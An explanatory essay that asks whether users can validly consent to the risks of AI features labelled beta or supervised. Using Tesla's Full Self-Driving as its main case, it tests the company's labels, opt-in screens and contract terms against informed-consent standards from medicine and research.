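# Can users meaningfully consent to the risks of AI features labelled beta?

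## What beta and supervised labels mean

Companies often release artificial intelligence (AI) features that still fail some of the time. They use a beta label, such as "beta", "experimental" or "research preview", to warn users that a released feature is unfinished and may fail. Some of these features are also supervised, which means that the feature performs a task itself while the user must watch it and correct its errors. The terms of use usually make the user responsible for the result. This arrangement relies on consent, because much of the risk passes to the user once the company has given a warning and the user has agreed.

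The fullest evidence comes from driver assistance. In late 2026, a Tesla owner in an American city who selects Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on the car's touchscreen sees a pop-up window. The owner's manual, in its chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, instructs the owner to touch "Yes" after "carefully reading and understanding" the window. After that, the owner can start a drive with a single tap. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.20.6.10* (2026), the car will start from a parked position, change lanes, turn at junctions and park at the destination. Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7* (2026) adds that the driver doesn't have to press the brake to confirm unless the owner has switched that check on. What the owner has accepted depends partly on what "beta" and "supervised" mean, and the use of both words has changed.

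### Beta testing in software

Software developers traditionally test a program in stages. In alpha testing, the company's own staff try it, perhaps with a few close associates. In beta testing, a limited number of outsiders try a nearly finished version, because real users do things that no developer foresaw. The software entrepreneur Brad Templeton describes the traditional arrangement in *Tesla's use of the phrase "beta test"* (2019). Most customers stay on the stable version, while a few volunteers, who usually pay nothing, take a version with more features and more bugs. In return for early access, the volunteers report what goes wrong.

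Web companies loosened that bargain in the 2000s. Google kept the word "beta" on Gmail from 2004 to 2009, by which time many millions of people used it as their ordinary e-mail. Templeton calls the habit "perpetual beta". Almost no software is finished and nearly all of it has bugs, so a label meaning "unfinished, expect bugs" fits almost any program. Using the label this loosely did little harm with e-mail.

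A beta label has more serious consequences in a car, because testers and customers want different things from the same product. According to Templeton, a proper beta tester deliberately stresses the system to find its faults and does not use it for anything life-critical. Failures are useful to such a tester, and a sensible one makes sure they do little harm. A customer who relies on a paid feature to get to work needs it to succeed, and is in the car when it fails. Templeton grants that Tesla drivers contribute to testing by reporting bugs and through their cars' automatic reports, but points out that users of every product do the same after release.

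*Ethical Implications* (Vincent, 2018), a student paper on Autopilot, notes that beta releases are common for phone apps and web applications but unusual in the car industry. CleanTechnica's *What Does Tesla Autopilot "Beta" Mean?* (2016) complains that Tesla's rivals sold far weaker driver assistance with no beta label, though it allows that they might not have needed one because the limitations were so obvious to drivers. A buyer who compared two cars by their labels could easily have mistaken the worse system for the safer one.

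### Levels of driving automation

"Beta" describes a stage of development. Engineers separately describe how much of the driving falls to the person in the seat, using levels defined by the standards body SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, sets out six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). They specify how the driver and the system divide what the standard calls the dynamic driving task: steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to objects and events on the road. Most of the dispute over consent concerns Level 2 and its boundary with the levels above it.

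| Level | What the system does | What the person must do | The person's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and take over at once when necessary | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | Performs the whole driving task, and asks for help when it cannot go on | Stay ready to answer a request to take over | Fallback-ready user |
| 4, high automation | Performs the whole driving task, and brings the car to a safe state itself if something fails | Nothing | Passenger |

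The step from Level 2 to Level 3 is larger than the numbering suggests. A Level 3 system that needs help must request it, and according to SAE International (2016) it can keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. A Level 2 system doesn't have to give this warning, so the driver must both detect the failure and correct it in whatever time is available. Marketing terms like "Level 2-Plus" blur this distinction. One of the standard's drafters rejected them in an interview with SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), saying "There are no in-betweens!"

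J3016 assigns these roles according to the system's design, regardless of what the person is doing. Someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on "still has the role of driver, even while s/he is neglecting it". This is reasonable for a technical standard, but it means that classifying a feature as Level 2 is no evidence that people supervise it well, or that they can. The level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so one car can offer features at several levels.

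Every system below Level 5 also has an operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which it is designed to work. SAE International (2021) includes geography, time of day, weather and type of road in its definition. A narrow domain gives the user a simple rule, such as using the feature only on motorways. Tesla sets very few such limits. Its American support page, also titled *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, offers the feature for "any type of roadway, including residential and city streets". Yet a Level 2 driver's duties include deciding whether and when it is appropriate to have the system on, according to the standard's list reprinted in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. With a domain that broad, the type of road does little to help the driver decide.

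### Tesla's labels from 2015 to 2026

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015 and offered Autosteer, the steering function that keeps the car in its lane, as a beta. The label drew wide attention in the summer of 2016, after a Model S on Autopilot passed under a truck's trailer, killing the car's driver. In a statement printed by Traffic Technology Today, Tesla stressed that Autopilot was off by default and that drivers had to acknowledge that the technology was "still in a public beta phase" before they could enable it.

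Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, then explained "beta" in two ways. In posts that CleanTechnica collected, he defined a beta as any system with less than a billion miles of real-world driving behind it. Ten days later, in *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Musk (2016) wrote that Autopilot was "not beta software in any normal sense of the word". He said that Tesla validated every release internally before customers received it, and used the label "to decrease complacency" and to signal that the system would go on improving. Tesla would remove the label once Autopilot was about ten times safer than the average American vehicle. The first test measures use rather than safety, so a system could pass it without being any safer than an ordinary car.

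Musk also argued against delaying Autopilot's release. He said it was already safer "when used correctly" than a person driving alone, so holding it back for fear of bad press or lawsuits would be "morally reprehensible". This is a serious argument if the safety claim holds, but "when used correctly" makes much of the safety case depend on the user. Templeton suspected that Tesla also wanted legal protection. Tesla knew that drivers might grow complacent and that it would face lawsuits, and a customer who has agreed to be a beta tester will struggle to bring a failure-to-warn claim, which alleges that a maker did not adequately tell users of a danger. Both motives may well have been at work, and neither requires the owner to test anything.

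In October 2020 Tesla began sending a more ambitious product, Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, to a small group of owners whom Musk described as "expert and careful drivers". It made turns in traffic and changed lanes on ordinary streets. Axios' *We're all guinea pigs for Tesla's latest self-driving tech* reported that the wider FSD package cost $8,000, soon to rise to $10,000, and that a coalition of self-driving companies, nonprofits and academics thought it dangerous to have untrained consumers validate such software on public roads. Apart from the price, this looked more like a traditional beta test, in which a few users try an unfinished version. Musk had disclaimed that sense of the word for Autopilot in 2016, but he later applied it to FSD Beta, explaining that internal testing could not cover every hardware configuration in every condition, "hence public beta".

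In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who quotes the remark, distinguishes a system's functional level, which is what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. FSD was functionally Level 2, as Tesla had told California's Department of Motor Vehicles, but its name described a different goal, and "beta" indicated Tesla's progress toward it. Smith adds that, under J3016, it is incorrect to classify an automated driving feature as driver assistance merely because road tests require a supervising human. On this reading, the owner was a test driver for a self-driving system. SAE International (2020) provides separate guidance for test drivers, including how companies should train them and run the tests. Tesla maintained that FSD was a Level 2 feature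 with a customer at the wheel, and it instructed that customer in writing to pay constant attention. Smith replies that California expects much the same of a professional test driver.

The number of people with FSD Beta in the United States and Canada had grown to 160,000 by September 2022, according to Surf Wiki, an open reference site. That November, Tesla opened it to every North American owner who had bought the option, but kept the "beta" label for another year and a half.

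Tesla removed the beta label in the spring of 2024 and renamed the product Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In *Tesla Full Self-Driving Comes Out Of Beta, But Must Be Supervised*, Stumpf (2024) found no acknowledgement of the change outside the software's release notes, so owners did not learn whether the product had met either of Musk's old thresholds. At about the same time, Tesla gave a free month of FSD to every American owner whose car could run it. The new name came some months after the California DMV accused Tesla of false advertising, a case the agency recounts in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*.

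Tesla's change from "beta" to "supervised" replaced a description of the software with an instruction to the driver. "Beta" implied that the software was unfinished and that this stage would end, whereas Tesla could keep "supervised" for as long as it sells the product. An owner could reasonably take the removal of "beta" to mean that the software was finished, even though the owner's duties had not changed.

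By late 2026 Tesla's name for the system depended on the country. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reports that Tesla now sells it in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving". The German transport ministry had called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the system does not take over the full driving task. TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe* reports the same change for Britain. Lambert found that the new German page was little more than a translation of the American one with the name changed, and that it kept the promise to drive "almost anywhere". In the United States the product was still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and sold for $99 a month.

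Tesla still runs something close to a real beta test by sending some versions to a limited group of early-access users first. FSD V15 reached that group in November 2026, with a claimed 25-fold drop in critical interventions by drivers. Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla did not give the starting figure.

*Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla aims to allow unsupervised FSD in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only in cars that join its Robotaxi fleet, which operates inside small mapped zones. This operational design domain is much smaller than the area open to supervised cars, which may go almost anywhere. The difference is a rough measure of how much Tesla relies on the owner to supervise the car.

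Makers of chatbots and of agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, use similar labels. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview", and Anthropic released its Claude model's ability to operate a computer as a "public beta" in 2024. Tesla's cars now also have a chatbot feature labelled beta, which EV Inventory's *Tesla 2026.2 Release Notes* (2026) lists as "Grok with Navigation Commands (Beta)".

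### What a touch on "Yes" leaves open

Tapping "Yes" does not settle whether Tesla told the owner about the risk, whether the owner understood it, or whether the owner's agreement determines who is responsible for a crash. People on both sides tend to argue one of these points as if it settled the other two.

Tesla's case is strongest on whether users are warned. heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that the company argues in its suit against the California regulator that nobody can buy or use these features without seeing the warnings. That is probably true of the buyer, but less clearly true of a spouse or friend who borrows the car, although Tesla addresses its instruction to remain attentive to "you and anyone you authorize". A person who reads that a car may do the wrong thing at the worst time also learns only that failures happen, not how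 often or on which streets.

Understanding is harder to establish, because it depends on everything else the owner has seen and heard, including the product's name. The manual calls for a touch after reading and understanding, but the touch doesn't show whether the owner did either. An owner might also remember that the driver must stay attentive but not know which situations the car handles badly.

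Tesla's support page tells owners that they are responsible for the car's speed and control "at all times". J3016 also classifies them as the driver, but an engineering standard does not determine who pays for an injury. An owner who fully understood the warning could still have a good claim that the design was unreasonably dangerous, and misunderstanding it would not necessarily excuse an owner who was looking at a phone. Pedestrians are not party to any agreement between the owner and Tesla.

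## What valid consent to a risk requires

Doctors, judges and philosophers have worked out the requirements of consent most fully for medicine and medical research, where one person asks another for permission to do something risky to them. In these fields, a person gives informed consent when they are competent to decide, have learned of the material risks, understand them, and voluntarily authorise the act. A material risk is one that a reasonable person would weigh in deciding whether to agree.

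Consent matters because it changes what other people may do. For example, a patient's valid consent makes an operation lawful treatment rather than battery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person always consents to an act under a certain description. Someone who agrees to a physical examination for cancer has not agreed to the same touching for another purpose.

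### The five elements

Most accounts divide informed consent into competence, disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness and authorisation. A serious failure in any of these can invalidate the consent, although philosophers disagree about how much comprehension it requires.

Competence is the ability to make the decision. LIMSWiki's *Informed consent* breaks it down into expressing a choice, understanding the relevant facts, appreciating how they apply to oneself, and reasoning from them. Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) calls it a gatekeeping concept because it determines whose decisions others must honour. Unconscious patients and young children lack competence, while nearly every adult car owner has it. But unlike a patient under anaesthetic, who has nothing left to do, the user of a supervised feature has agreed to perform a task, and a person competent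 to agree to it may still do it badly.

Disclosure fails when the person asking for consent withholds or misdescribes a material risk. *Informed Consent*, by the bioethicists Millum and Bromwich, gives the example of a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor inserts a needle into the lower spine. A form that mentions a passing headache "in rare cases" would mislead patients, since up to a third of them get a spinal headache, which is not trivial. Leaving the headache out would also mislead them, because patients expect a doctor to mention any common and unpleasant side effect. Disclosure also fails if a researcher recites every risk in jargon, or in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish.

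Comprehension is harder to secure. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of American cancer patients who had joined clinical trials, in which 29% wrongly agreed that the trial treatment had been proven to be the best for their cancer and another 40% were unsure. The survey also found that 64% did not recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard care, even though the patients had a great deal at stake and had gone through a formal consent process. If valid consent requires understanding such facts, much medical research proceeds without valid consent.

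A choice isn't voluntary when someone else controls it through threats, deception or manipulation. Faden and Beauchamp require a choice to be substantially free of such control, but not free of all influence. Giving someone good reasons or making an ordinary offer doesn't count as control. A driver who pays for a feature because it makes commuting easier is acting voluntarily. A company that punished a refusal by disabling something the driver already owned would have a much weaker claim to voluntary consent.

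Authorisation, the act of giving permission, is easy to overlook because it usually takes only a second. Millum and Bromwich imagine a doctor who asks to draw a patient's blood. The patient mishears, thinks the question is about traffic on the highway, and says yes. The patient is competent and under no pressure, but has not authorised the blood draw. Permission also has limits that nobody needs to spell out. A nurse who took two pints and said the patient had agreed to a blood draw would be deliberately misreading the agreement. A driver who touches "Yes" believing that it only completes the set-up is rather like the patient who misheard.

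### How much a doctor must disclose

In February 1959, the neurosurgeon William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old with severe pain between his shoulder blades. Spence did not mention that roughly 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he had lost almost all movement from the waist down. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later.

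In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that doctors must disclose material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position would probably give it weight in deciding whether to go ahead. Most American courts at the time looked to what local doctors customarily told their patients. The appeals court rejected that standard because it let the profession decide how much patients could know. The trial judge had ended the case before it reached the jury, and the appeals court ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether Dr. Spence should have disclosed the risk.

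Whether a risk is material depends on its severity as well as its likelihood, so even a very small chance of death can be material. The judges cited earlier cases in which doctors had to disclose a 1% chance of hearing loss, but also one in which a doctor was not liable for failing to disclose a 1.5% chance of losing an eye. They declined to draw a clear line between significant and insignificant risks.

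A doctor's duty to disclose risks also has limits that matter for consumer products. A doctor need not mention dangers that people of average sophistication already know about, such as infection after surgery, and cannot disclose a risk the doctor doesn't know about. A patient who sues must show that the undisclosed risk materialised and that a prudent person would have refused treatment if told of it. A doctor who makes a reasonable effort to explain has met the duty, even if the patient doesn't fully understand. Gutmann Koch (2024) argues that the law should go further and require doctors to make sure patients have understood.

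The British courts adopted a similar test much later. Nadine Montgomery was just over five feet tall and had insulin-dependent diabetes. Diabetic mothers face a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Montgomery had said she was worried about the baby's size, but her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't tell her about this risk because McLellan thought a grave outcome was very unlikely. In diabetic mothers, about 0.2% of shoulder dystocia cases injure the nerves to the baby's arm, and fewer than 0.1% end in cerebral palsy or death from a trapped umbilical cord. During the birth in October 1999, the baby's shoulders stuck, and he went without enough oxygen for up to 12 minutes and developed cerebral palsy.

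The Scottish courts found for the health board because some responsible doctors would also have said nothing. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that McLellan should have disclosed the risk and discussed a caesarean section. Under its test, a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

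The judges added that percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material, because materiality also depends on what the patient hopes to gain and what the alternatives are. They described the doctor's role as a dialogue aimed at understanding. A doctor doesn't fulfil that role by "bombarding the patient with technical information", let alone by routinely demanding a signature.

Spence and McLellan defended their silence in much the same way, saying that patients who heard about the risk might refuse the treatment the doctor preferred. Neither court accepted this defence, and the UK Supreme Court treated McLellan's prediction as further evidence that she should have disclosed the risk. By the same reasoning, a company that expects customers to switch off a feature once they learn how often it fails has good evidence that the failure rate is material.

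The British judges also wanted the law to treat patients as adults who can accept responsibility for risks to their own lives and live with the results. Companies that release unfinished features say something similar about their users, but in *Montgomery* patients take on that responsibility after a doctor has taken reasonable care to inform them.

### The rules for research on people

Treatment is meant to help the patient, whereas an experiment exposes people to risk partly to produce knowledge for others. A beta test shares some of that purpose, so in this respect its users are closer to research subjects than to patients. The main American rule on consent to research is section 46.116 in title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), which covers research that federal agencies conduct or support. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a parallel rule for clinical investigations,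 in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* (1981). Neither rule ordinarily covers a carmaker that improves its own software by watching how customers use it.

Under section 46.116, investigators must give people enough opportunity to consider whether to take part, and must tell them what a reasonable person would want to know. The consent process must begin with a short presentation of the key reasons for and against joining, and the rest may not be just a list of isolated facts. Millum and Bromwich welcome this change. They argue that long, legalistic consent forms look like the terms and conditions people click through every day, so the format suggests that nobody expects them to be read closely.

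Investigators must tell research subjects which procedures are experimental, what risks are reasonably foreseeable, and what alternatives might suit them better. If the study involves more than minimal risk, they must also say whether subjects will receive compensation or treatment for an injury. Subjects may leave at any time without penalty. Where appropriate, investigators must warn that a procedure may carry risks nobody can yet foresee, and promise to share significant new findings that might change a subject's mind.

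The statement about unforeseeable risks is the closest thing in the rule to a beta label. In a study, it supplements the description of known risks and can't replace it.

Section 46.116 also bans exculpatory terms. A consent form may not make subjects waive their legal rights or appear to do so, and it may not release the investigator or sponsor from liability for negligence. In draft guidance, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the FDA explained that language is exculpatory if its general effect is to free someone from blame or appear to do so. Policy & Medicine's *FDA Guidance on Informed Consent* (2011) gives their example of a forbidden term, in which a subject gives up compensation for research injuries. No similar ban applies to the screen on which a Tesla owner touches "Yes".

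The ban makes sense because accepting a risk differs from excusing carelessness. A volunteer can accept that a new drug may cause liver damage even if the researchers do everything properly. They have much less reason to accept a wrong dose from a researcher who did not read the label, and they usually cannot estimate how likely such a mistake is.

Research rules do not always require informed consent, however. An institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, may waive it only if the research poses no more than minimal risk, would be impracticable without the waiver, and would not harm the subjects' rights or welfare (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

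### What consent is for

Philosophers disagree about why consent has these requirements, and their answers affect how strictly to apply them to a screen in a car.

Faden and Beauchamp, who ground consent in autonomy, distinguish two senses of informed consent. In autonomous authorisation, a person gives permission intentionally, with substantial understanding and without being controlled by others. Effective consent is permission that satisfies the rules of a hospital, court or other institution. A patient who signs the correct form without understanding it has given effective consent but has not autonomously authorised the treatment. A thoughtful 15-year-old may autonomously authorise an operation but be unable to give effective consent because the hospital requires a parent's approval. Tapping "Yes" to turn on a beta feature counts as effective consent, since the feature then becomes available.

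The autonomy account has trouble with people who don't bother to understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who receives a simple explanation, could follow it with a little effort, and doesn't try. The patient's choice is hardly autonomous, but it seems unfair to blame the doctor. Many people who tap through a warning are in this position. One possible answer is that a real opportunity to decide autonomously is enough for valid consent, so the quality of that opportunity matters.

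Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill treat consent as a protection against wrongs such as assault, deception and coercion, which people already have a duty not to commit. On this account, consent waives a specific duty for a specific purpose and leaves the others in force. A patient who permits an incision waives the surgeon's duty not to cut, but not the duty to cut carefully. The account gives little support to a general agreement to accept "all risks", because such an agreement barely identifies what the person is waiving. As the encyclopedia also notes, preventing abuse doesn't explain why a doctor who gives an excellent explanation, then sees that the patient has misunderstood, should try again. The doctor has deceived nobody, so defenders of the account have to appeal to other reasons as well.

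Millum and Bromwich argue that disclosure and understanding are separate requirements. They imagine a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. In one case, the researcher knows only about A and B. She discloses both and says there may be unknown risks. In the other, she also knows about C but tells the participant exactly the same things. The participant understands the same facts in both cases, yet the consent seems valid when the researcher doesn't know about C and invalid when she hides it, so the participant's understanding can't explain the difference. Millum and Bromwich conclude that disclosure exists mainly to stop the person asking for consent from controlling the decision by withholding information.

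They derive two fairly precise standards from this. A researcher must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the participant would reasonably expect to hear it. The participant needs to understand only that someone is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be permitting. His consent can be valid even if he does not understand the risks.

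On this view, a user can validly accept a feature whose failure rate nobody knows, provided the company says the rate is unknown. If the company knows the rate and withholds it from users who would reasonably expect to hear it, their consent is in doubt. A company could therefore protect the validity of its users' consent by never measuring the failures. Millum and Bromwich discuss the similar case of a researcher who hasn't read the journals, and say she breaches a separate professional duty to be well informed. The judges in *Canterbury* likewise noted that when a doctor doesn't know of a risk, there may be a question of whether the doctor should have known. Consent alone doesn't solve this problem, so someone else has to require the company to measure the failure rate.

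The account of consent that demands the least understanding fits a blood test better than a feature the user must supervise. A patient can permit a blood draw without knowing its risks, because the nurse does the work. A driver who accepts a supervised feature agrees to catch its mistakes, and can't fully understand that job without some idea of what the mistakes are. So even under this account, the user of such a feature probably has to understand something about how it fails.

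### Ladders, skis and company experiments

Informed consent may seem like the wrong standard for a consumer product. People buy ladders, skis and ordinary cars without anyone obtaining their informed consent, even though all three kill people. Companies also experiment on customers constantly, as the blog post *Experiments and Consent* (jefftk, 2019) argues in reply to a complaint that Uber was testing self-driving cars on public roads without consent. Online companies show different versions of a page to different visitors, and UPS tested delivery routes and found that avoiding left turns saved effort. Few people think UPS should have obtained signed consent first.

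jefftk proposes that if it is acceptable to do either A or B, it is acceptable to run an experiment comparing them. On this view, notorious experiments such as leaving patients' syphilis untreated were wrong because they harmed people, and would have been wrong without any research purpose. Uber was similarly at fault for putting a car on the road that could not reliably recognise pedestrians and would not brake to reduce the force of a collision. Anyone who wants to hurt people or violate a duty to them should still need their consent.

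Much of this is right. Calling a product an experiment doesn't make it more dangerous, and a consent form wouldn't have made Uber's car fit for the road. But the rule applies only when both options are acceptable, which is often disputed for an unfinished driving feature. A delivery company can safely assume that both of its routes are tolerable, but a company that releases a feature partly to discover how it fails has less basis for that assumption.

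The medical standard is also less rigid than the objection suggests, because what people must learn depends on three things. The first is the severity of the risk. The *Canterbury* judges thought that even a very small chance of death could be material, and review boards can waive consent for research only when the risk is minimal. The second is novelty. A surgeon doesn't have to explain that wounds can become infected, because that is common knowledge, but a new kind of failure is not. The third is the gap in knowledge between the parties. A skier can look at the slope, whereas a patient depends on the surgeon for almost all information about the operation.

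Millum and Bromwich reach a similar conclusion using the example of Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains an experimental brain implant. Billy may technically have given valid consent, but they think it would be wrong to enrol him, because the duty to make sure people understand becomes stricter as the stakes rise.

The risks of driving an ordinary car are severe but neither novel nor mysterious, and drivers have training and a licence. The risks of a feature that drives the car itself, and that changes with each software update, are severe, novel and mysterious. The risks of a chatbot that suggests recipes are at least not severe, and a plain notice that it makes mistakes may be enough.

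However, a carmaker doesn't owe its customers everything that a surgeon owes a patient. The *Canterbury* judges based the duty to disclose partly on the trust that patients place in doctors, which they contrasted with arm's-length dealings. They observed that "caveat emptor", or "let the buyer beware", is not the norm for medical services, which leaves open whether it is the norm elsewhere.

People can buy a ladder without giving informed consent to its risks largely because the manufacturer remains responsible if the ladder is defective, so the buyer's agreement matters little. But if a company argues that users should bear a loss because they accepted the risk, that acceptance must be genuine. The company can avoid this demanding standard by keeping the responsibility itself.

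Informed consent is a poor fit for some decisions outside medicine. When an engineering project affects a whole district, nobody can list everyone at risk, and giving each of them a veto would stop almost any project. The same problem arises with people exposed to a stranger's car on a public road. A customer who chooses a feature is identifiable and has a real power to refuse, so informed consent can apply to that customer's own risk. But the customer can only accept or reject what the company has already designed, and has no say in making it safer.

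### Conditions for a beta feature

The following checklist adapts these requirements to an unfinished AI feature. How strictly each condition applies depends on how severe and novel the risk is and on how much more the company knows than the user.

- The person who accepts the risk is a competent adult and is the person who will use the feature.
- The company has made a reasonable effort to learn how the feature fails, and admits what it still doesn't know.
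- Before use, the company discloses the material risks it knows about, including roughly how often, where and how badly the feature fails, along with the reasonable alternatives.
- The user understands what the feature does, what the user must do while it runs, and enough about its failures to do that job.
- The user knows that the touch or click accepts a risk, and can refuse or stop later without a penalty.
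- The company tells existing users when an update or new evidence materially changes the risk.
- The agreement covers specific risks to the user. It doesn't excuse the company's negligence or accept danger on behalf of anyone else.

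## What labels and terms do to responsibility

Tesla spreads its warnings, instructions and legal terms across its advertising, the order, the touchscreen, the manual, the messages during a drive and the penalties for inattention, instead of giving owners a single consent form. Some of this material describes risks, but much of it records agreement, defines misuse or limits what Tesla might have to pay. After a crash, data from the car can show whether the driver complied.

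### The advertisement and the order

In July 2026 Tesla posted a video of Lois, a 93-year-old in San Diego who uses FSD (Supervised) to run errands and visit her family. "I don't have to wait for someone," she says. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) points out that Lois must still watch the road. Brian White, a lawyer who handles crash cases, told Osmonbekov that people with slow reactions or failing sight are "a poor backup for the software". White has a professional interest in such claims, but the advertising does give older people a reason to rely on a car that the terms require them to supervise.

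Ordering a Tesla takes about 10 taps, according to MATR's *Bought a Tesla?* (2026), which reprints the opening of a San Francisco Chronicle story. The buyer accepts hyperlinked terms by placing the order, whether or not they open the link.

Those terms, in Tesla's *Motor Vehicle Order Agreement*, don't mention driver assistance. Their arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge or jury. They also limit the buyer's remedy under the agreement to the order fee, deposit and transport fee. Another clause supersedes earlier "oral statements" and "communications" about the car, so a buyer who relied on a video or a salesperson's assurance will struggle to make it part of the contract. Regulators can still pursue false advertising, regardless of the contract.

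An owner who pays for FSD by the month also accepts the subscription agreement on Tesla's legal page. Under it, drivers are "always responsible" for the safe operation of the car, and the owner's subscription counts as agreement by anyone else who drives it. In a dispute, Tesla will reimburse at most one monthly payment, or $99 at the late-2026 price. The agreement also makes activation depend on the features achieving reliability "far in excess of human drivers", so a subscriber who can already activate them might reasonably conclude that they have reached that level.

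Some Tesla owners can no longer check the terms they agreed to. Oliver Abcarius paid for Full Self-Driving in August 2019, when Tesla sold it without the word "supervised". He told Electrek that Tesla had since added the word to his documents and that the link to his purchase agreement no longer worked (*Tesla retroactively added ‘supervised’ to FSD contracts owners signed years ago*, 2026). Electrek confirmed the problem with other owners and suspects Tesla of hiding evidence. The cause might also be a clumsy renaming of the product in Tesla's records, but either way these owners would have trouble proving the original terms.

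Tesla has also added conditions after customers have paid. Electrek reports that a lawyer named Dobin paid $10,000 for FSD, hoping it would help his wife stay independent as her motor skills declined. He then found he couldn't turn it on without a high enough "safety score", a condition he said the contract never mentioned.

### The opt-in screen and a research consent form

The opt-in screen for FSD Beta was much blunter than the contracts. Edmunds reported that in October 2020, owners had to accept a notice that the car "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" before they could use the feature. Tesla then told them to keep their hands on the wheel, pay extra attention and not become complacent. Apart from the warning that the car may fail, the text is mostly instructions, which drivers promise to follow by accepting it.

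The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency responsible for car safety, asks for consent very differently. It is funding a University of Iowa study of how people use driving automation. The study uses a driving simulator, so participants can't hit anyone, but NHTSA's *Informed Consent Document* (2025) estimates that the consent form takes 20 minutes to complete.

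| Element | Study consent form | FSD Beta opt-in screen |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Two simulator drives lasting about an hour in all, with an e-mail task during the second | Supervise the car on public roads and be ready to act immediately |
| Risks disclosed | Mild to moderate discomfort, usually for 10–15 minutes, and possible unknown risks | The car may do the wrong thing at the worst time |
| Help with understanding | A researcher reviews the form aloud and answers questions | None on the screen |
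| Freedom to stop | At any time, with pay for the time spent | At any time, but the owner has already bought the feature |
| Legal rights | Signing waives none | Separate purchase terms restrict claims |
| Record of agreement | The participant's signature, and the researcher's signed opinion that the participant understands | Acceptance on the touchscreen |

Participants in a simulator study, who risk eyestrain, therefore get more explanation than Tesla owners, who risk a collision. The comparison is a little unfair to Tesla, because much of the seven-page form covers recordings and privacy rather than danger. The form also doesn't test whether participants understand it.

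In the Netherlands, drivers must touch "I Understand", watch a video and pass a quiz before they can use FSD, according to Tesla's 2026 manual for that market. InsideEVs' *Tesla Drivers Must Pass A Quiz To Enable FSD In Europe* calls the quiz quick, and Jalopnik's *European Tesla Owners Now Have Full Self-Driving* lists its two questions. Drivers must pick out the image in which the system is active, and state whether they are responsible for safe operation while it is on. They can pass without knowing any situation that the car handles badly. Tessie's *Version 2026.21.100* (2026) shows that a July 2026 software release also required the tutorial and quiz.

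Tesla has softened its warning. The notice in the July 2026 release notes, which Tessie reproduces, still tells drivers not to become complacent and adds that FSD does not make the car autonomous. It no longer says that FSD may do the wrong thing at the worst time. Tesla may consider that sentence out of date because FSD has improved a great deal since 2020, but the new notice doesn't mention failure.

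### The manual, the strikes and the crash data

Drivers who want to know what might go wrong have to open the manual. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* lists ten kinds of situation in which they may need to intervene, including construction zones, debris, multi-lane turns and encounters with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla adds that these are "only a fraction" of the possibilities and that the car can suddenly swerve even when conditions appear normal. Tesla has dropped the beta label but still describes FSD as "an early access feature".

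This is Tesla's fullest disclosure, but the list is too broad to help a driver decide where to use the feature, since few city journeys avoid everything on it. Its breadth helps Tesla more, as a defence against failure-to-warn claims, because many crashes will resemble something on the list. Tesla also makes drivers responsible for learning the limitations. It tells them to anticipate the need for correction as early as possible but, in the chapter on using FSD, never to "make assumptions and predict" where the car will stop or continue. Drivers can follow both instructions only by expecting a failure at every junction.

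Tesla's cabin camera checks whether the driver is watching the road. A driver who ignores several warnings gets a "strikeout" and loses the feature for the rest of the trip. Five strikeouts suspend it for a week. In the American manual as of April 2025, Tesla forgave each strikeout after seven days without another, while the later Dutch manual halves that period. Taking over from the car does not count as misuse. With strikeouts, Tesla turns a general duty to pay attention into specific conduct that it can detect and penalise.

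The manual's definitions of misuse also matter after a crash. In the Dutch version, Tesla warns that the car may not brake for obstacles while the driver is pressing the accelerator. In July 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, reported on a Tesla that had hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Such evidence can clear a company that the public might otherwise blame, and is far more useful than the driver's earlier tap on a screen.

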